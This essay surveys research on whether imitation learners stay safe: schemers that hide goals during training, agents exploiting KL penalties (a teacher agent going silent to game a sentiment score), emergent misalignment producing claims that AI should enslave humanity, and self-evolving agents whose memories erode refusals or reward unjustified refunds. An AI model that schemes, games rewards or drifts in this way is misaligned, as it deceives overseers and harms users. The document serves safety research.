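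Cohen and Hutter first reply that the optimiser doesn't need the beliefs this plan requires. Training selects only for accurate prediction, so the optimiser can treat each prediction as a self-contained event. It doesn't need to believe that it will still exist after the next weight update, or that it is a program on a computer.

Their second reply is that training would damage the schemer. The network must also contain a part that predicts humans, and during training the schemer only approves that part's output, so a fixed "yes" would work just as well. Training would therefore tend to reuse the schemer's weights for something helpful, such as spotting exceptions, or let them decay. If weight decay shrinks an unused weight by 0.01% at each update, less than 0.005% of it is left after 100,000 updates. The schemer cannot steer the many weight changes that follow, because approving is its only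 safe choice.

Cohen and Hutter admit this reply isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. If the schemer and the honest predictor share weights, training might preserve both. They expect the schemer to fade even then, just as a network that can identify both images and sounds would get worse at sounds if trained only on images.

Imitating a learner makes sharing more likely. To predict people who plan and learn, the network may need parts that plan and learn, and training will preserve those parts because they lower the loss. Training would still tend to remove a hidden goal and the decision to conceal it.

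Both replies also concern training. Once the weights are frozen, no update can remove a bad goal. A frozen model that can still learn from its context could pick up a new goal after release, without having deceived anyone in training. The first reply is also weaker for language models, because they train on text that explains how companies train and release language models.

### Three other arguments

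Paul Christiano's Cartesian demon argument (2016), which he considers only possibly correct, is that a predictor that considers every program will consider some that simulate intelligent beings. These beings output accurate predictions and then insert errors that serve their own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to select our world from many others, and that a simpler program could do this without them.

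Cohen and Hutter draw the character destiny argument from a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, in which a text imitator comes to treat its own output as the story of a superintelligent AI. They reply that a human author couldn't write a plan for taking over the world that would work, so a good imitation of the author couldn't either. This reply assumes the imitator is no more capable than a human, so it would not cover an imitator that had learned more than any author knows.

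In his rational subroutine argument, Yudkowsky (2023) claims that anything able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but distinguish between computing a plan and carrying it out. An imitator might work out which emails a person would send to order a computer, but nothing happens unless someone sends them. The distinction matters less for agents whose outputs go straight to an email program.

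### Imitating someone for 1,000 years

For an imitator that really learns, the safety argument holds only if the imitator resembles the people in the training record and also changes as a person would, including over periods longer than any in the record.

Byrnes asked Wyeth why, if developers could copy a particular adult, Joe, along with the way he learns, they shouldn't run a million copies of him at 100 times human speed to work on AI safety. Wyeth replied that it might be hard to imitate a person faithfully for 1,000 years. It isn't clear what a faithful imitation would do, because nobody has lived that long. At 100 times human speed, the copies would live through 1,000 years in ten.

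A small error in how the copies change could become large over that time. Suppose Joe's concern for other people stays constant, but the imitator's falls by 0.1% a year. After 50 years it still has 95% of its original concern, a difference that would be hard to detect in records of behaviour. After 1,000 years it has 37%.

Even a perfect copy of Joe's brain wouldn't settle whether the learner would be safe. Someone would have to decide whether the copy's memory should fade with age, and how it should respond to outliving everyone Joe knew. The theorem by Cohen and colleagues about imitators that ask for help doesn't apply, because it requires a demonstrator who can answer, and Joe can't demonstrate how he would behave at 600.

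Real people's values also change as they learn. Wyeth thinks a person can become a better decision-maker and keep the same values. One of his readers disagreed, saying their own values had changed considerably after they shed years of state propaganda. That change may well have been an improvement, but it shows that a faithful copy of human learning might not keep its original values. In a discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, another reader worried that humans, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances.

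Shorter runs avoid much of this problem. Developers could get 1,000 years of work by running 12,000 copies for a month each, and a month of work is well within human experience. But each copy would have only a month to develop new ideas and would have to pass them on in notes. Wyeth expects this approach to produce much less capable AI than other methods would.

### Wyeth's plan

Wyeth's own plan, developed with the researcher Abram Demski, is meant to raise intelligence in small steps without changing values. He calls it adversarially robust augmentation and distillation. It starts with a principal, a person whose values the developers are willing to trust. The developers build a slightly more intelligent advisor, and the principal takes its advice only under strict rules. They then train an imitator on the pair's actions. This imitator becomes the next principal and gets a more intelligent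 advisor.

The rules have to protect the principal from an advisor that may be hostile. In one of Wyeth's examples, the principal can take $6 or accept a gamble. The gamble picks one of ten coded numbers at random and pays $10 if a certain binary digit of the decoded number is 1. The principal can't decode the numbers but can check the advisor's answers. If the advisor decodes seven numbers and all seven would pay, the gamble is worth at least $7 on average, so the principal should accept. If the advisor decodes only five and all five would pay, the gamble is only guaranteed to be worth $5 on average. The principal should take the $6, because the advisor may have withheld five losing numbers.

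But suppose the remaining five numbers use a code that the advisor can't break. It then can't know whether they would lose, so the principal can give each an even chance of paying. The gamble is now worth

$$0.5 \times \$10 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times \$10 = \$7.50$$

and the principal should accept. Knowing the advisor's limits makes its advice more useful.

Most of the mathematics for such rules doesn't exist yet. Wyeth estimated a 25% chance of catastrophic failure even if everyone carried out the plan correctly. He relied on Cohen and Hutter for the safety of the copying step.

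### Byrnes's dilemma

Byrnes objected that the copying step would either lose too much ability or be unsafe. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he grants that a language model can imitate Joe as he is today and Joe after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but argues that it can't imitate the learning in between. A purely imitative successor would therefore lose a human principal's ability to spend months learning to understand a new subject, which is the ability that matters most for research.

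Developers could restore that ability by adding a separate system for continual learning. But that system would keep changing the successor for reasons other than making it resemble a person, so Cohen and Hutter's argument would no longer cover it. Byrnes imagines a Pac-Man program that learns from people who are kind to the ghosts. If reinforcement learning then trains it to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind.

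Penalising the new learner for straying from the imitator may not solve this. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a penalty isn't a reliable safeguard when the imitator is a Bayesian model of a trusted person.

Wyeth first suggested that the loss of ability might not matter. If imitators can't cope with unfamiliar situations, perhaps other AI systems won't be able to either, which would make them less dangerous. Byrnes replied that AlphaZero learned Go without a demonstrator and would have done so even if no human had ever played, so the weakness of imitators is no evidence that other systems will be weak.

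Wyeth's main reply was that a model can imitate learning too, so the successor could keep learning without a separate objective that would pull it away from human behaviour. That would avoid the dilemma, but Liang and Lai have so far shown only that a transformer can learn a simple update rule by imitation, not anything like human learning.

The reply still leaves a safety problem. For the system to stay safe, the copied rule would have to change its values in much the same way as Joe's learning would change his. Byrnes thinks human learning is largely reinforcement learning. If so, a faithful copy would need to include whatever the brain treats as rewards, and a small error in those rewards could gradually shift the system towards a different goal.

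Continual learning would also make it harder to build an advisor that is only slightly more intelligent than the principal. Byrnes points out that nobody can tell how good such a system will be at cybersecurity until it has studied the subject for a long time, and even then it might have new ideas while advising the principal.

Wyeth later doubted that the plan would work, for a different reason. The principal needs to know which things the advisor can't compute, but a language model can do a huge amount of calculation during pretraining and store the results in its weights. In the gamble, an advisor that seems unable to break the second code might have learned to break it in pretraining. It could then have chosen five losing numbers, and the gamble would be worth $5 instead of $7.50. He still thinks the plan could be useful for theoretical work.

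His essay *Paradigms for computation* explains why this problem may be hard to fix. He doubts that researchers will ever understand how trained networks work, and he thinks it a bad sign for safety if they can understand the behaviour of advanced AI only indirectly. A commenter was less pessimistic about understanding the networks. Developers of an imitated learner might have to trust an update rule they can't inspect, after testing it for much less time than they plan to run it.

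### Safety at each grade of learning

How far we can trust the resemblance argument depends on what the imitator can learn after its weights are frozen. The experiments on synthetic tasks and on imitating reinforcement learners are evidence of task learning, the middle row of the table.

| Grade | What the imitator can do | Safety argument that applies | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task recognition | Choose among skills it copied in training | It behaves like the people in its training record, and developers can test it on familiar tasks | Harmful behaviour in the record, or rare errors repeated over many uses |
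| Task learning | Learn a new task of a familiar kind from its context | It behaves like a person learning a similar task, and what it learns disappears when the context is cleared | Planning limits that are too loose in unfamiliar situations, or harmful goals that it picks up from context and saves in notes |
| Open-ended learning | Build new concepts and skills beyond anything in the record | Its learning process resembles a trusted person's, so its values should change as that person's would | Small errors that grow over time, abilities no human has had, and no human record to compare it with |

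## Safety when the weights keep changing in use

Safety tests run before release cover the weights people will use if developers then freeze the model, but only the starting point if the weights keep changing. Suppose a model refuses all 3,000 harmful requests in a test. Its developers can then be about 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than one such request in 1,000, but only for the weights they tested. A company that updated its model every five hours, as Cursor has done at its fastest, would release about 1,750 versions a year, and a week-long test would be 33 versions out of date when it finished.

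The training goal also continues to shape the system after release. Each update moves the system towards lower loss or higher reward, and can change its behaviour in situations that nobody thought to test.

### Pac-Man and the ghosts

Byrnes's Pac-Man agent first copies players who are kind to the ghosts and then trains on the game's score. In the arcade game, a dot is worth 10 points, while eating all four ghosts after one power pellet is worth 3,000. Whenever the agent happens to eat a ghost, the next update makes it more likely to eat another.

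The reward determines the direction of this change. If the game deducted 5,000 points for each ghost eaten, the same updates would make the agent at least as careful as the players it had copied. If the agent kept training on recordings of kind players instead, the updates would tend to correct any lapses. An agent trained on the score before release would eat ghosts even with frozen weights, but testers could see it doing so.

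Updating the weights has two other effects, whatever the agent's goal. The agent now playing is no longer the one that passed the tests, and training can damage behaviour that the new data don't cover. For example, if the agent spends a month on levels without ghosts, changes to shared weights may alter how it treats ghosts later, even without any reward for hurting them.

### A penalty for moving away from the imitator

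A common remedy is to reward the agent for its score but charge it for behaving differently from a base policy, usually an imitator of people. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi_0$ the base policy and $R(y)$ the reward for output $y$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The sum is the relative entropy, or KL divergence, of the agent from the base policy, and $\beta$ controls how much it costs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that does best under this penalty:

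$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the base policy eats a ghost 1% of the time it can, and the reward is 1 for eating it and 0 for sparing it. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy eats ghosts 2.7% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$ it eats them 60% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ over 99%. But if the base policy never eats ghosts, the agent won't either, however small $\beta$ is, because the penalty for eating one would be infinite.

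Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, worked out what this does to safety. Let $s(y)$ be the safety of an output and $w(y) = e^{R(y)/\beta}$. For the best policy, average safety changes by

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

with both quantities measured under the base policy. In the Pac-Man example with $\beta = 0.2$, the share of ghosts spared falls by 59 percentage points. If reward and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and average safety stays the same. Cho and colleagues think this is realistic for well-designed rewards, such as a reward for correct answers in mathematics. It is clearly false for the Pac-Man score. The formula describes the ideal endpoint of training, so it leaves out accidental damage along the way.

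### Why an ideal imitator makes a poor base policy

The penalty would be more reliable if the base policy were the trusted people themselves. An imitator only approximates them, and the imitation loss barely penalises it for allowing actions they never take.

Suppose people never press a certain button, but the imitator presses it 1% of the time. An agent that also presses it 1% of the time receives no penalty, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

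In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show how an agent could exploit this if the base policy is a Bayesian imitator that considers every program. Suppose something happens that has never happened before in the agent's history. From then on, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while its total divergence from the imitator, over the rest of its life, stays below about $\Delta$ bits, where

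$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi) + d$$

Here $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program for $x$, $U$ is the function that the agent maximises, and $E$ is the new kind of event. $v\xi$ is the target reward level multiplied by the probability the imitator assigns to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant. The limit doesn't depend on how long the agent runs or how safe the demonstrators were.

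The proof pairs every candidate demonstrator with a twin that behaves identically until $E$ happens, then switches to maximising reward. The twin's program is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. No observation before $E$ can distinguish the two. When $E$ happens, the imitator therefore still assigns some probability to a sudden switch, and the agent can make that switch for a one-time penalty of about $\Delta$ bits. If $\Delta$ is 100 bits, or 69 nats, the penalty averages less than 0.0001 nats per action over a million later actions.

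More training data helps very little, because some simple events will still not have happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

The danger also depends on the agent's reward differing from what people want, so that nearly maximal reward is bad. The agent must also be clever enough to find the strategies that achieve it, such as taking control of its own reward. No real imitator is an exact Solomonoff inductor, and although the theorem shows that a suitable policy exists within the limit, training might not find it.

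To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The Mixtral-8x7B base model served as the base policy and played the student. Another model scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and this score was the reward. The agent could diverge from the base policy by at most 10 or 20 nats in each 256-token conversation. The researchers built this limit into the network because an ordinary penalty either prevented learning or became negligible once the agent found a good strategy.

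With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5, and the agent's silence left room for many replies. The agent used most of its allowance early in the conversation, and staying silent after that used very little more. With 10 nats, it was silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons, and above the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

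An allowance of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the base policy does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps responding with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from the imitator's. Longer conversations with the same total allowance did not make silence less frequent, so a low average divergence per token is a poor guide to safety. The experiment supports the idea that agents exploit simple behaviours that an imitator hasn't ruled out. But the behaviour was harmless, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the models were too weak to test the full theorem.

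Their alternative uses the cautious imitator that asks for help, described earlier, as the base policy. If three leading candidate models of the demonstrator assign probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 to an action, a Bayesian imitator that weights them equally would take the action 1% of the time, while the cautious imitator uses the lowest probability and never takes it. If the true demonstrator is among the leading candidates, the cautious imitator never makes an action more likely than the demonstrator would. Any limit on divergence from the imitator then also limits divergence from the demonstrator.

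The cautious imitator may allow no action, in which case the agent must stop and ask a person. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. Limiting the agent to what the imitator allows could also hold back useful abilities. One reader of the paper pointed out that people might reasonably reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps they would never have taken themselves.

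### Narrow training that spreads

Imitating bad new examples can also cause drift. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), the model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

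The size of the effect depends heavily on the test and the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original researchers picked their eight main questions after seeing interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate of misaligned answers was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned in both training runs.

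The misalignment also appeared late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps, before its alignment had measurably fallen. Across the seven affected runs, stopping at the last safe point preserved an average of 93% of what the models learned about the task. A system that never stops training can't rely on this method unless someone keeps checking its alignment.

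Other kinds of bad examples affect smaller models too. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, produced broad misalignment in models with 7 to 14 billion weights by training them on harmful responses about medicine, finance and sport. The misalignment spread more to prompts that asked for the same kind of response, such as advice, than to prompts on the same subject. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also trained models on these three subjects. Depending on the training subject, between 26.8% and 34.5% of the models' answers to prompts outside that subject were misaligned.

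A single safety score can hide such changes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and 13 training datasets, and found that models with similar overall scores could misbehave in very different ways.

The reward can also drift, because many systems get their rewards from another trained model. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), training reward models on 1,000 harmful comparisons changed which answers they preferred in seven other subjects. One model never preferred the harmful answer before this training, but preferred it in 86.0% to 97.3% of cases afterwards. An agent that kept learning from such a model would pursue a different goal from the one its developers had tested.

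### Agents that learn from their own experience

Those experiments used deliberately harmful data, which a careful developer would try to remove. Safety can also decline when an agent learns from ordinary work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that had trained themselves with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them, and found that all of them had become less safe. When they tracked two models over 200 training steps, safety fell gradually.

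Written memory can have a similar effect even when the weights don't change. Shao and colleagues let an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B write down strategies from three rounds of software repair. With these notes in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. Telling it to treat the notes as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

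Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller but consistent effect in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven models memories of harmless web and household tasks, then tested them on harmful ones. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose for every model on all three benchmarks. On a web-browsing test, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o's memories with extra instructions of the same length, only 38% succeeded, so longer prompts weren't the main cause.

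The memories mostly described how to finish a task, not when to refuse one. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but made the agents refuse harmless requests too.

Memory can also cause sudden changes. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer service agent whose weights never changed behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds lead to good ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60 of 100. As in the Pac-Man example, the agent was following a measure of success that differed from what its employer wanted.

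### Imitation and reinforcement from the same start

Direct comparisons suggest that training by imitation changes a model more than training by reward does, at least over short runs. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Some copies imitated correct answers, while others earned a reward for succeeding, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. When both kinds were equally good at the new task, the rewarded models had kept nearly all their earlier abilities and the imitators had lost much more.

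The reason seems to be where the training examples come from. A model trained with rewards learns from its own outputs, so training mostly strengthens good answers that it already gives. A model trained by imitation has to match someone else's answers, even if its own were equally good.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, and a model gives one 70% of the time, the other 20%, and a wrong answer the remaining 10%. Removing only the wrong answer moves the model 0.11 nats from where it began, by the measure used in the penalty. Imitating a teacher who always gives the less common correct answer moves it 1.6 nats. In a small experiment with images, Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the model's existing behaviour, and a model that imitated those labels forgot even less than one trained by reward.

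The model's distance from the original, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in that small experiment and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the correlation it found between distance and forgetting was only moderate, at 0.52. Distance is therefore a useful warning sign, but it can't replace a safety test.

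Cho and colleagues tested Qwen models on five collections of harmful prompts. Models trained by imitation became more harmful, while those rewarded for correct answers in mathematics or code stayed about as safe as before. The imitation-trained models came from other projects and had trained on different data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. Rewarding answers that a computer can check is also not enough to prevent drift, since Shao and colleagues found that Absolute Zero, which uses such rewards, reduced safety.

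None of these comparisons lasted for months, and most of the rewards had little to do with safety. The comparisons show that a short period of reward training can be gentler than imitation, but not that a learner would remain safe if it kept training on a flawed reward.

### Four systems compared

| System | What developers can check before release | What can drift in use |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen imitator | The weights people will use, on a sample of possible contexts | Behaviour within one context, until someone clears it |
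| Frozen model with written memory | The weights and the first set of notes | The notes, which people can read and delete, and any behaviour that depends on them |
| Imitator that keeps training on demonstrations | The starting weights, the choice of demonstrators and the rules for screening new data | Behaviour moves towards the new demonstrations, with possible forgetting and spread from bad examples |
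| Reinforcement learner that keeps training on reward | The starting weights, the reward and any limit on distance | Behaviour moves towards whatever earns reward, including mistakes in the reward |

A model that keeps learning by imitation has an advantage over a reinforcement learner if trusted people keep supplying the demonstrations, because its training goal still favours human behaviour. It loses this advantage if it starts imitating its own outputs or those of a model that has drifted. Askin and colleagues found that a student model can pick up misalignment from a teacher even if the student writes all the text and the teacher only scores each token.

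A frozen imitator that had learned how to learn would be harder to check than the table suggests, because its behaviour could change over a long context as much as that of a system with written memory. Clearing the context would still undo the change.

### Correcting errors after release

Continued training can also repair a system. Suppose people have a million conversations with a system each day, and a fault affects one in 10,000 of them. If developers fix the fault in five hours, it affects about 21 conversations. If they wait 90 days for the next release, it affects 9,000.

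Training a misaligned model on good responses can improve its behavior well beyond those examples. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned models on good responses to one kind of task in one subject, and almost any choice of task and subject brought misalignment close to zero. But when Shao and colleagues gave further safety training to a model that had trained itself, its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

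An imitator may also need to keep learning to imitate people well, because its own actions can take it into situations that the demonstrators avoided, such as a ditch that a careful driver never enters. If a demonstrator then shows it what to do, an imitator with frozen weights can use that help only while the demonstration remains in its context.

Developers can keep some of the safety of a frozen model by testing each new version before it replaces the last and saving the old weights so they can revert to them. They should compare each version with both the original release and the previous version. If every update lowers a safety score by 0.1 points and the tests can detect only a one-point fall, comparing consecutive versions will never detect the decline, even after 100 updates have lowered the score by ten points. A comparison with the original would detect it after about ten updates.
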